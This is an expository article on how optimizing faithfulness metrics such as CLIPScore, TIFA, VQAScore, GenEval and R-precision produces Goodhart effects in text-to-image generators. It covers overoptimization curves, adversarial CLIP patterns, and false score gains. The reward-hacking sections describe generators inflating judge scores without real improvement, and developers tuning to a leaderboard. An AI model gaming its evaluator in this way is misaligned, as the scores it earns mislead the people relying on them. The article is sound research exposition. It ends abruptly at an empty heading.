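# Goodhart effects when prompt-faithfulness metrics are used to train and select image generators

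## How prompt faithfulness is scored, and what optimizing a score can do to it

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E or Midjourney, turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. The picture can look like a photograph and still not match the prompt. This happens most often when the prompt is compositional, meaning that it asks for several objects with particular attributes, numbers or positions. For example, given the prompt "three red apples left of a blue cup", a generator may draw two apples, put the cup on the wrong side, or swap the colors. This prompt has six atoms, or parts that a viewer can check one at a time: apples, three, red, cup, blue, and left of.

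People can check images by eye, but doing so for every new model costs too much. A faithfulness score is an automatic measure of how well an image matches its prompt, and the judge is the model or program that computes it. Developers use these scores to grade finished generators. Since 2017 they have also used them as training losses, as signals that steer an image while it forms, as filters that keep the highest-scoring of many candidates, and as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a generator makes images, receives a score for each and shifts toward whatever scored well. In all these roles the score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want from the image. A generator can raise a proxy in ways that nobody would count as an improvement, which is a case of Goodhart's law. How this happens with images depends a good deal on what the judge computes.

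### Similarity between two vectors

The simplest judge is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and each outputs a single vector, a list of 512 numbers in the version that Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used. Training pulled the vectors of a true pair toward the same direction and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. To score a picture, one puts the prompt through the text network, with the words "A photo depicts" in front, puts the picture through the image network, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

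CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here c is the text vector and v is the image vector. The factor of 2.5 only stretches the scale. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine and generally saw values between zero and about 0.4. If a correct picture of the apples and the cup had a cosine of 0.32, its score would be 0.80.

CLIPScore is the standard embedding-based score, though Hessel and colleagues built it to grade captions of existing images, not generated images. It worked well for captions, scoring a correct caption above a copy with one wrong noun phrase (such as "a bicycle" in place of "a motorcycle") 87% of the time. When they introduced the score, they also suggested trying it as a reinforcement-learning reward for captioning models.

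CLIPScore is weak at judging composition. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that CLIP's text network can act as a "bag of words", treating "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" as nearly the same. They ran CLIPScore on Winoground, which tests matching two pictures with two easily confused captions. It got every match in a set right 7.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing and 85.5% for people. An incorrect picture of three blue apples left of a red cup can match the prompt's individual words but not how they are combined, and might score 0.79 or 0.81 when the correct picture scores 0.80. An optimizer would still act on differences of that size, even though they don't measure faithfulness.

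### Questions about the picture

A visual question answering (VQA) model takes an image and a question and returns an answer. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, turned this into a score by having a language model, GPT-3, write a quiz from the prompt. GPT-3 lists the elements of the prompt and writes two questions for each: one that a faithful picture answers with "yes" ("Are there three apples?") and one whose answer is the element itself ("How many apples are there?", with a choice of 1, 2, 3 or 4). Another language model then answers the questions from the prompt alone, and any question on which the two models disagree drops out. The VQA model takes what is left of the quiz while looking at the picture. The score is the share of the N questions on which its answer equals the expected one:

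TIFA = (1/N) × (number of matching answers)

For the running example, six atoms give twelve questions if all the questions pass the filter. A picture that shows two apples but is otherwise correct fails the two questions about number and scores 10/12, or 0.83. A developer can see what went wrong from the failed questions, but not from a cosine. TIFA also agrees better with human opinion. Across 800 images that people had rated from 1 to 5, its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore.

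The VQA model's mistakes directly affect the score. The best of the five models that Hu and colleagues tried agreed with people on 84.5% of questions. If that error rate held for the apples, even a flawless picture would lose nearly two of its twelve points, and a generator in training would raise its score by drawing whichever kind of apple the VQA model recognizes most easily. Hu and colleagues expected TIFA to be used for reinforcement learning and for reranking, which means generating several images and keeping the one with the best score. They judged it fast enough for both, at about 1.6 seconds per image.

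Lin and colleagues dropped the quiz. Splitting up a prompt works badly when its parts depend on one another; from a sentence about someone talking happily on the phone while another person sits angrily, a successor of TIFA produced the question "is the someone happy?". Their VQAScore puts a single question and reads off the probability that the VQA model gives to the answer "Yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no.")

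On Winoground and a similar test, VQAScore scored two to five times as high as metrics like CLIPScore. Because its result is a probability and not a count of right answers, it can register small changes in a picture, which helps in training. But nobody can see where the number comes from. A picture with two apples might get 0.6 where the correct one gets 0.9, with nothing to show that the count is wrong. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) also found in *GenEval 2* that VQAScore estimates from any one VQA model tend to move away from human judgment as newer generators appear.

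### Boxes, counts and colors

Detector-based scores replace the general-purpose judge with an object detector and a set of rules. The best known is *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023). It has 553 prompts, all from six templates: one object, two objects, two to four copies of an object, one object in a color, two objects in a given position, and two objects in two colors. The objects are the 80 categories of COCO, the photo collection the detector was trained on. They include apples and cups, but no template combines number, color and position, so GenEval would have to split the running example into several prompts. Suppose instead that it applied all its rules to the example at once.

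The detector draws a box and an outline around every apple and cup it finds. Normally a detection needs a confidence of at least 0.3. For counting the bar is 0.9, because several objects of one kind tend to set off a crowd of spurious low-confidence boxes. There must be exactly three apples. For color, the program crops the picture to each object's box, paints everything outside the outline gray, and lets CLIP pick the nearest of ten color names (so an embedding-based judge sits inside the detector-based one). Position is a matter of geometry. An apple counts as left of the cup if

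x(apple) < x(cup) − 0.1 × (w(apple) + w(cup))

where x is the horizontal center of a box and w its width. With an apple 100 pixels wide centered at 150 and a cup 120 pixels wide centered at 400, the apple has to lie to the left of 400 − 22 = 378, and it does. The image scores 1 if every check succeeds and 0 otherwise. Two apples instead of three means 0, however good the rest.

Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations of 1,200 images and found that GenEval's results matched the annotators' judgments 83% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore, with a cutoff tuned separately for each task, reached 80%. GenEval's advantage was therefore modest overall, but it was 22 percentage points on counting.

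GenEval's errors come from how it detects and checks objects. It can put touching apples in one box and miscount them. Its outline of a cup may include the hole in the handle, so that the color check includes the background behind it. The detector was trained mostly on photographs and makes mistakes on clip art. A suitcase under a table, an example from Kamath and colleagues, is likely to fail even when it is drawn correctly, because the two boxes overlap so much. GenEval can also be too lenient. Outside the counting task it sets no upper limit on the number of objects, so an image of three books and two laptops passes when the prompt asks for a book and a laptop. On balance, GenEval seems to have been too strict. IF-XL, the best generator in the original study, scored 0.72 in human ratings and 0.61 on GenEval.

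### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in data tends to break down once someone tries to use it "for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) argues that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, which often occur together but have different remedies.

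Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than an imperfect measure. Write the proxy as the true goal plus random error. Whoever picks the image with the highest proxy value is then picking partly for the goal and partly for a lucky error. Generate 100 pictures of the apples and the cup, keep the one with the best TIFA score, and it will probably be better than average and probably also one that the VQA model overrated. (Keeping the top-scoring image of N is best-of-N selection.) If goal and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

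Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

so a judge whose errors vary as much as the true quality of the images delivers half of what its score promises. No inexact measure escapes this, but it is a mild problem. Selecting harder still helps, only less than it appears to.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization produces images unlike any on which the proxy was shown to work. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and stresses that there may be little warning. A detector trained to recognize apples in photographs might give its highest confidence to an evenly spaced row of smooth red discs that no one would take for fruit. Its accuracy on photographs would not reveal this problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as what usually happens under strong optimization. Early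 in training, a high proxy reward goes with real quality, but the model then starts to produce outputs of kinds that the judge's training data barely covered.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Suppose a detector is more likely to find every object in pictures with plain backgrounds, and these pictures also tend to be correct because simple scenes are easier to draw. Training can then push the generator toward plain backgrounds everywhere, which makes detection easier and raises the score without making the generator better at drawing the requested number of objects.

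Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a company that knows a leaderboard uses GenEval and wants first place might tune its model on prompts of the form "a photo of three apples". The ranking then becomes worse evidence of how well the model follows prompts in general, which is what the leaderboard's readers want to know. The adversary here is the developer, since a generator in training has no intentions toward the judge, even if its outputs can look like deliberate attempts to fool the judge.

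Further optimization can be wasted or do damage, depending on how the judge's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the first case weak and the second strong, and proved that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines which occurs. Long tails favor the strong case. For images, a long tail means that the judge enormously overrates a few of the possible pictures. A thorough optimizer can produce these pictures even though ordinary sampling hardly ever does.

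### The over-optimization curve

The best measurements of this process come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as a system optimizes a proxy harder. Asking people at every step would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model (a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer) as the "gold" standard instead. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels as proxies. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy, by best-of-N selection or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

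They measured how far optimization had gone by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the tuned model gives every output the same probability as the original did and grows as the two distributions separate. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × d) for best-of-N selection

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning

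where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Both curves climb, peak and fall. Setting the slope of the best-of-N curve to zero puts its peak at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The proxy reward kept rising throughout. This is over-optimization: pushing a proxy so far that it goes up while the true goal stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-N formula from runs with N up to 1,000 and then tested it on a run with N up to 60,000, where it held.

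They linked the constants to the forms of Goodhart's law. Regressional error alone makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy but can never turn it downward, so it shows up in α. They attributed β, which accounts for the downturn, mostly to extremal failure. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped.

Two of their results matter for anyone trying not to optimize past the peak. First, reinforcement learning moved the model much further from the original, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N selection did for a similar effect, since selection can only choose among outputs the original model already produces. (The divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for four candidates and only 5.9 for a thousand.) A distance that is safe with one method may therefore be unsafe with the other. Second, a KL penalty, a training term that keeps the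 tuned model close to the original, did not improve the gold reward at any given distance and had an effect similar to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this second finding could be sensitive to their settings.

The shape of the 2022 curves has held up in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that tune on preference data without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's verdicts serve as the gold standard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 curves as its closest empirical precedent.

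It is less clear how far they carry over to images. The gold standard was itself a model, so the curves leave out any gap between that model and human judgments. The proxies were also trained on the language model's own outputs, whereas CLIP was trained on web images and GenEval's detector on photographs, not on outputs from the generators they now score. An image generator may therefore start closer than the language models did to the limit of what its metric can score reliably, in which case the peak would come after less optimization. This is a guess that would need to be checked against human ratings.

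### What a higher score can mean

A gain in a generator's faithfulness score after training or selection may be false, meaning that the judge finds more correct atoms but people looking at the same pictures do not. When training produces a false gain by exploiting a weakness of the judge, this is usually called reward hacking. The direct test is to have people check the atoms. A cheaper test is to use a held-out judge, one not used for training or selection, but this helps only if it makes different mistakes from the original judge. For example, CLIPScore would be a poor check on GenEval's color results because GenEval already uses CLIP to classify colors.

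Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generator, Janus-Pro, with a detector called Grounding DINO as the only source of reward. The detector's score rose steadily, but VQAScore, which was not used in training, showed no consistent upward trend. This suggests the gain was at least partly false, although VQAScore could also have missed a real improvement.

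Another possibility is that the gain in faithfulness is real but the images get worse in other ways. People may find three red apples left of a blue cup more often, but the apples look like plastic, or every picture shows the same bare table. A faithfulness score misses these problems when the prompt doesn't specify realism or variety. In the same experiment, scores for human preference and image quality fell as the detector's reward rose, and the pictures became simpler scenes with the objects in the middle. Malformed objects also appeared, including distorted tennis rackets and duplicated limbs. On a separate benchmark, WISE, however, the detector-trained model scored higher than the original on both realism (0.41 against 0.36) and consistency with the prompt (0.29 against 0.24). Because the automatic measures of quality conflict, only human comparisons can settle what was lost in exchange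 for the extra faithfulness.

Generators can also really improve, until they score so near a benchmark's ceiling that the remaining differences mean little. This is called saturation. *RAISE* (2026), a method that refines pictures over several rounds without training the generator, reaches 0.94 on GenEval, with 100% on two-object prompts and 98% on colors. A lead of one or two points at that level is hard to interpret because GenEval's judge originally disagreed with people on about one image in six. Benchmark drift, a fixed judge's growing disagreement with people as the images it grades change, makes such a lead even harder to interpret. Kamath and colleagues found that GenEval now shows both saturation and drift.

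If GenEval is strict enough to reject some correct pictures, a generator that followed every prompt perfectly but was not tuned to GenEval's detector would still score below 1. To score higher, it would have to stop making the correct pictures that the detector rejects, such as three apples in a pile.

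## 2017–2020: early generators trained and graded with the same text-image encoder

Between 2017 and 2020 most text-to-image systems were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator makes pictures, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs. In many systems the discriminator also judges whether a picture fits its caption. *AttnGAN* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) added a faithfulness score as a further training loss, then graded the finished generator with a test that used the same encoders as the loss. Many later papers copied both the loss and the test.

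### A matching model inside the loss

The score comes from the Deep Attentional Multimodal Similarity Model, or DAMSM. Like the later CLIP, it has one encoder for text and one for images and compares their vectors. The text encoder outputs a vector for each word and one for the whole sentence. The image encoder is Inception-v3, a network pretrained to classify photographs, with one new layer on top. It outputs a vector for each of 289 regions of the picture (a 17 × 17 grid) and one for the whole picture.

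DAMSM compares an image and its caption at two levels. At the sentence level, it takes the cosine similarity between a vector for the whole image and a vector for the whole caption. At the word level, it computes a weighted average of the image's region vectors for each word, with the most weight on the regions that best match that word, and takes the cosine similarity between this average and the word's vector. In "a red bird with a short beak", for example, the word "beak" should be compared mainly with the part of the image that shows the beak. DAMSM then combines the word similarities into one number.

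To turn a match into a loss, DAMSM makes captions compete. In a batch of 50 pictures and their captions, the probability that picture i belongs to its own caption is

P(caption i | picture i) = exp(10 × s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(10 × s(i, j))

where s(i, j) is the match between picture i and caption j and the sum runs over all 50 captions. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, plus the same term with pictures and captions swapped, at both levels. Xu and colleagues first trained DAMSM on real photographs and then trained the generator to minimize

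total loss = GAN loss + λ × DAMSM loss

so that λ sets how hard the matching score pushes.

R-precision is a test taken from information retrieval. The generator produces an image for a caption it has not seen in training. That caption and 99 randomly chosen ones are then ranked by the cosine similarity between their sentence vectors and the image's vector. The image passes if its own caption ranks first. R-precision is the share of 30,000 images that pass, and random guessing would give 1%.

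The training loss and R-precision are almost the same calculation, and they use the same two encoders. At the sentence level, the loss rewards the generator when the true caption has a higher cosine similarity to the generated image than 49 other captions, and R-precision checks whether it has the highest similarity of 100. Testing on new captions guards against memorization but not against a generator that has adapted to the encoders.

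Xu and colleagues varied λ on CUB, a collection of about 12,000 bird photographs:

| Weight λ | R-precision | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| No DAMSM | 10.4% | 3.98 |
| 0.1 | 16.6% | 4.19 |
| 1 | 35.0% | 4.35 |
| 5 | 58.7% | 4.35 |
| 10 | 63.9% | 4.29 |

The Inception Score measures picture quality without using the caption. It is high when the Inception-v3 classifier labels each picture confidently and the labels vary across the set. Between λ = 1 and λ = 10, R-precision nearly doubled while the Inception Score stayed about level. The first row is not directly comparable with the others because its generator also used an older text encoder.

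Xu and colleagues concluded that the larger weight gave pictures that fit their captions better. That is probably partly true, since a generator that scores 16.6% must leave out much of what its captions describe. But the ablation can't show how much of the gain came from more faithful pictures and how much from a better fit to the encoders. They chose the final λ by raising it until the Inception Score began to fall on held-out data, which gave 5 for birds and 50 for COCO's more complex everyday scenes. The final models reached 67.8% on birds and 85.5% on COCO, though some of the birds had several heads, eyes or tails.

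A later change in batch size had a similar effect. In *Object-driven Text-to-Image Synthesis via Adversarial Training*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained their generator, Obj-GAN, for ten more epochs with batches of 64 instead of 16. R-precision on COCO rose from 86.2% to 91.1% and the Inception Score from 27.4 to 30.3. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better), fell only from 25.9 to 25.6. Li and colleagues suggested that the DAMSM loss plays a larger role in a larger batch. This fits the formula above, because each picture's caption is compared with 63 wrong ones instead of 15, which is closer to the 99 in the test. The extra training may also have contributed.

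### Generated pictures outscore photographs

*Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Hinz, Heinrich and Wermter, 2019) reports an R-precision of 68.6% for real COCO photographs paired with their own captions. All eight generators with a listed score did better, from 74.5% for MirrorGAN to 91.9% for DM-GAN, although their images were easy to tell from photographs.

They pointed to the shared encoders as a likely cause. The generators seemed to have learned to make pictures very white when the caption mentioned snow or skiing, very blue for surf or beach, and very green for grass or savanna. Such a background is often enough to pass. If the true caption is about a person on a snowy hill and the 99 others are about giraffes, cars and bedrooms, a plain white picture may well match the true caption better than any of the others. A real photograph could match it less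 closely, because the person covers some of the snow.

The generator OP-GAN draws objects with a separate set of layers. With those layers switched off, its pictures showed only background. Its R-precision fell from 89.0% to 72.7%, but that was still higher than the score for photographs.

*Realistic Image Generation using Region-phrase Attention* (2019) reports that R-precision falls as more wrong captions are added to the ranking, and it adds a version with 29,999 of them. The extra captions make it harder for an image to pass just by having a white background, but a generator trained with the same encoders that grade it keeps its advantage.

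A score above that of photographs doesn't by itself prove that something is wrong. A caption describes only part of a photograph, so a generator that draws only what the caption mentions could in principle match it more closely. Scoring the images with a different encoder is a better check. In *Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Koh and colleagues (2021) used an independent encoder trained on Conceptual Captions, a separate collection of images and captions. Photographs scored 69.4%, about the same as with DAMSM, while SD-GAN, an earlier generator, scored 51.7%.

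This could happen without anyone trying to game R-precision. During training, the DAMSM loss pushes the generator to change every pixel in whatever way raises the encoder's score, whether the gain comes from a better match or from the encoder's errors. Whitening the snow is an easier change for the generator to make than drawing a skier. A different encoder also makes errors, but the generator has not trained on them, so they should inflate its score less.

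The text encoder can add to the problem, because AttnGAN's generator also gets its caption vectors from DAMSM. If the encoder gives "a red bird with black wings" and "a black bird with red wings" nearly the same vector, the generator has little information about which bird to draw, and a metric that uses the same encoder will score either bird as a match.

DAMSM distorted the Inception Score as well, since both rely on Inception-v3. *Layout-Bridging Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Liang, Pei and Lu, 2022) compared COCO generators trained with and without the DAMSM loss. DM-GAN had a higher Inception Score than AttnGAN with the loss (32.3 against 23.6) but a lower one without it (11.7 against 12.2). Liang and colleagues' own generator scored 23.0 without DAMSM and 38.4 with it, which is higher than the 34.9 that Hinz and colleagues had measured for photographs. Judging from sample pictures, Liang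 and colleagues thought the loss made almost every model's output worse. They gave no ratings for that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the scores. Still, it casts doubt on how Xu and colleagues chose λ, because the measure they used to decide when to stop relied on the same image network as the loss.

### An object detector as an outside judge

Hinz and colleagues proposed a judge that had no part in training. Semantic Object Accuracy (SOA) uses YOLOv3, an object detector trained on COCO photographs. For each of COCO's 80 object classes, they collected the validation captions that imply such an object, had the generator draw three pictures per caption (one for the very common class "person"), and checked whether the detector found the object. The main version, SOA-C, averages over the classes:

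SOA-C = (1/80) × Σ (share of class c's pictures in which the detector finds c)

A second version of SOA, SOA-I, averages over pictures, so common objects count for more. SOA checks only that an object is present. GenEval, a later metric, also checks count, color and position.

On SOA-C, photographs scored 75.0% and the best generator 35.9%, a far more believable gap than R-precision had shown. To test whether the score agreed with people, Hinz and colleagues had five generators each draw one picture for each of 5,000 random COCO captions. On the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, 200 participants saw a caption with its five pictures in random order and chose the one that depicted it best. Each caption was judged twice, giving 10,000 choices.

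| Generator | Chosen as best | SOA-C | R-precision | Inception Score | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OP-GAN | 25.2% | 35.9% | 89.0% | 27.9 | 24.7 |
| DM-GAN | 22.4% | 33.4% | 91.9% | 32.3 | 27.3 |
| Obj-GAN | 21.0% | 27.1% | 87.8% | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| AttnGAN | 16.8% | 25.9% | 83.8% | 23.6 | 33.1 |
| AttnGAN-OP | 14.7% | 25.5% | 82.4% | 24.8 | 33.4 |

Only SOA-C ranked all five generators in the same order as people did. Hinz and colleagues named SOA and FID as the best predictors, but in their results R-precision came closer to the human ranking than FID did. R-precision swapped only the top two generators, whereas FID put Obj-GAN last and people put it third. They reported that the Inception Score did worst. Five generators are too few to settle which metric is best, and the one that won on both SOA and human votes was their own. The table does suggest that an inflated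 score can still rank similar generators fairly well, provided they all had the same advantage, even though the level of the score had lost its meaning.

SOA is also flawed because its detector relies heavily on surface texture, as its creators, Hinz and colleagues, acknowledged. A shapeless blob with black and white stripes can count as a zebra, so a detection rate of 80% doesn't mean that people would recognize the object in 80% of the pictures. Hinz and colleagues argued that generators could not easily overfit to SOA because the detector was not part of training. However, *TISE* (2021), a study of evaluation methods, reports overfitting in SOA as well as in R-precision.

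### R-precision with a held-out encoder

The other remedy kept the retrieval test and replaced the encoders, as Zhang and colleagues had done. CLIP soon became a common choice. In *DSE-GAN*, Huang, Mao and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned it on the bird and COCO datasets and used it only for grading. AttnGAN scored 21.7% on birds and 55.1% on COCO in this test, compared with 67.8% and 85.5% in its own paper. Some of the drop may come from the CLIP test being harder, and Huang and colleagues give no score for photographs that would show how much. They still trained their own generator with the DAMSM loss.

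*StyleT2I* (2022) evaluated images with a CLIP model fine-tuned on the whole dataset, including the test split, on the grounds that such a model matches human judgments better. Including the test split is less of a problem than it sounds, because the generator is not trained with that model. The older practice also continued for a while, and *Fine-grained Cross-modal Fusion based Refinement for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) still reports R-precision "following AttnGAN".

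In Liang and colleagues' figures, the COCO scores of DM-GAN, OP-GAN, Obj-GAN and AttnGAN lay within about 8 points of one another when measured with an AttnGAN-style encoder. With CLIP, the order was the same but the scores were spread twice as widely, from 53.4% to 69.1%. However, CLIP disagreed with human voters about DF-GAN, which was trained without the DAMSM loss. DF-GAN had the lowest CLIP R-precision in the comparison, 39.1%, but received 10.9% of the votes in a human study, while AttnGAN received only 3.4%. The study was small, with 50 samples and 50 voters, and asked people to consider the layout of objects as well as the match to the text. DAMSM may have genuinely improved matching but somewhat reduced quality. Alternatively, the same colored backgrounds may also raise CLIP scores, in which case keeping CLIP out of training would not remove the error.

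CLIP also stopped being an independent metric once generators were built on it. Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so it shares a component with the metric, though not a training loss. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion's pictures get higher CLIP-based R-precision than the original photographs. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on better captions, R-precision rose only from 92.8% to 93.8%, while the share of pictures that human raters accepted as valid rose from 29% to 48%.

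## 2021–2022: CLIP as guide, selector and judge

OpenAI announced CLIP in January 2021. The DAMSM encoders used with earlier GANs were each trained on one small dataset, such as bird images, and researchers had to build them into the generator's training. CLIP was trained on a much larger, more varied dataset and could compare almost any image with almost any text, so anyone could attach it to a finished generator without further training. Some researchers used it to guide an image during generation, and others used it to select the best of many finished images. Researchers often used a CLIP model to grade the results too.

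### Following CLIP's gradient

CLIP's similarity score has a gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the score. A GAN draws its picture from a latent code, a list of numbers, and the gradient can be traced back through the GAN to that code as well. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, write the search as

maximize over ξ: cos(text vector of the prompt, image vector of g(ξ))

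where ξ is the latent code and g(ξ) is the picture that the GAN draws from it. The program starts from a random code, draws the picture, computes the similarity, moves the code a small step along the gradient and repeats. Neither network changes. The best-known program of this kind is *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), which takes 400 steps per picture. It had been public since April 2021, and within a year people had used it more than 10 million times through commercial websites.

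Plain gradient ascent often raises the CLIP score without changing what the picture shows. Liu and colleagues started from a picture of a dog and optimized it for "A photo of a cat". The score went up and the colors shifted a little, but the picture still showed a dog. They also made tiny changes directly to the pixels of a natural photograph, which easily gave it a much higher score but left it looking almost identical.

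A picture of the size CLIP usually takes has about 150,000 pixel values, and a gradient step can nudge all of them at once in whatever direction CLIP responds to most. Each nudge is invisible, but together they can move the image vector a long way. By contrast, turning a dog into a cat takes a large, coordinated change, and the pictures halfway there may score no better than the dog. CLIP's training pictures contained few if any of these fine patterns, so training did little to stop CLIP from scoring them highly. Pictures altered this way are called adversarial examples and are a case of extremal Goodhart. Generating pictures through a GAN rules out many of them, but the dog shows that it doesn't rule out enough.

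The usual remedy was to average the score over many randomly altered copies of the picture. Liu and colleagues shifted, resized and recolored the copies and covered parts of them. These changes leave a cat recognizable but tend to weaken the effect of patterns that depend on exact pixel values. With the averaged score, the same dog turned into a white cat. The plain CLIP score rose by a similar amount in both runs, so it could not have been used to distinguish the cat from the doctored dog.

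Crowson and colleagues used random crops along with flips, changes of perspective, color shifts and added noise. Their stated reason was that the gradient from a single view is too noisy. Patches of unwanted texture remained, so they added a penalty on large values in the latent code:

loss = CLIP loss + α × (mean of the squared values in the code)

*CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) optimized the position, thickness and color of 256 pen strokes instead of a latent code. Without the image alterations, the drawings still scored high but were nonsense to human viewers. The alterations don't remove the problem completely. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that averaging over 32 altered views gives recognizable pictures with an ordinary CLIP model, but that a CLIP model trained to resist adversarial changes gives pictures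 with much less fine-grained noise.

### Guidance in a diffusion model

By the end of 2021 diffusion models were replacing GANs. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. At step t, the network looks at the noisy picture x_t and predicts a mean μ and a variance Σ for the slightly cleaner picture that comes next, and the program draws that picture at random from this distribution. In *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021), CLIP guidance shifts the mean:

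μ̂(x_t | c) = μ(x_t | c) + s × Σ(x_t | c) × ∇(f(x_t) · g(c))

Here c is the caption, f and g are CLIP's image and text encoders, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image. The guidance scale s sets how strongly CLIP influences generation, with no guidance at s = 0.

The public CLIP models were trained on clean images, but the intermediate image x_t is mostly noise in the early steps. Hobby programs that guided diffusion with these models needed altered copies of the image and extra losses to get recognizable results. Nichol and colleagues instead trained new CLIP models on noised images and also gave the image encoder the step number t. From sample images, they judged their results to be at least as good as those of a popular program, with a much simpler method. Training on noised images prepares CLIP for the intermediate images, but it was not designed to stop a gradient from finding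 adversarial patterns.

The alternative, classifier-free guidance, needs no judge. Nichol and colleagues fine-tuned their generator with the caption left blank in 20% of the examples, so that one network learned to work both with and without a caption. At each step it predicts the noise ε in the picture both ways, and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε(x_t | blank) + s × (ε(x_t | c) − ε(x_t | blank))

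With s = 1, this is the ordinary captioned prediction. With s = 3, the prediction moves three times as far in the direction set by the caption. This can exaggerate whatever the generator associates with the caption, but there is no outside score to exploit.

### CLIP's ranking against people's

Nichol and colleagues compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance on COCO captions at increasing guidance scales. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score far more for the same worsening in FID. On trade-offs that did not involve CLIP, such as FID against Inception Score, classifier-free guidance did better or nearly as well. The researchers suspected that CLIP guidance was "finding adversarial examples for the evaluation CLIP model" rather than matching prompts better.

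To check, they showed people pairs of pictures and asked which one fit the caption better or, in a separate test, which looked more like a photograph. A tie counted as half a win for each. Human votes first settled the best scale for each method (2.0 for CLIP guidance and 3.0 for classifier-free guidance), and then the methods met at those scales. The results are Elo scores, the rating system used in chess:

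| People judged | Classifier-free guidance | CLIP guidance | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to caption | 110.9 | 29.3 | −106.2 |
| Realism | 82.7 | −73.2 | −88.6 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 82-point gap in caption matching means that people would prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance about 62% of the time, and about 71% of the time for realism, which reverses CLIP's ranking. But CLIP guidance beat no guidance by 136 points on caption matching, or about 69% of the time, while adding almost nothing to realism. The gain in faithfulness was therefore partly real, but the CLIP score exaggerated it enough to rank CLIP guidance above classifier-free guidance.

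Different CLIP models guided and graded the images. The guide was larger and was trained on noised images and on a partly different dataset, while the grader was a public model that OpenAI had released earlier. The grader's scores were still inflated. A held-out model from the same family can evidently share enough of the guide's errors that its scores don't reveal the problem.

The votes show that the CLIP score ranked the methods wrongly, but not what in the pictures raised the score. Adversarial patterns are a plausible cause, given how easily Liu and colleagues produced them. Realism may also have influenced how well people thought the pictures matched the prompts. In addition, the automatic scores came from 64 × 64 images, while people saw versions that a second model had enlarged to 256 × 256.

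Crowson and colleagues got the opposite result in a small human study, in which people rated from 1 to 5 how well pictures matched each of 12 prompts. The study used the reduced version of GLIDE that OpenAI had released, trained on filtered data. GLIDE averaged 3.3 with CLIP guidance and 2.3 with classifier-free guidance, and CLIP guidance scored higher on ten prompts and tied on the other two. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, even though its pictures were not selected and each GLIDE picture was hand-picked as the best of five.

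The two studies are compatible if CLIP helps most when the generator has learned little. The released GLIDE was much smaller than the one in OpenAI's comparison, and many of the prompts named art styles, which were probably more common in CLIP's training data than in GLIDE's. Classifier-free guidance can only amplify what the generator has learned. Crowson and colleagues also chose the prompts themselves and told raters to put how well an image matched the prompt above how good it looked, which suits a method that isn't designed for photorealism. Twelve prompts are too few to overturn the larger comparison, but they show that pictures made by following CLIP's gradient can satisfy people, at least with the safeguards in place.

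### The best of 512

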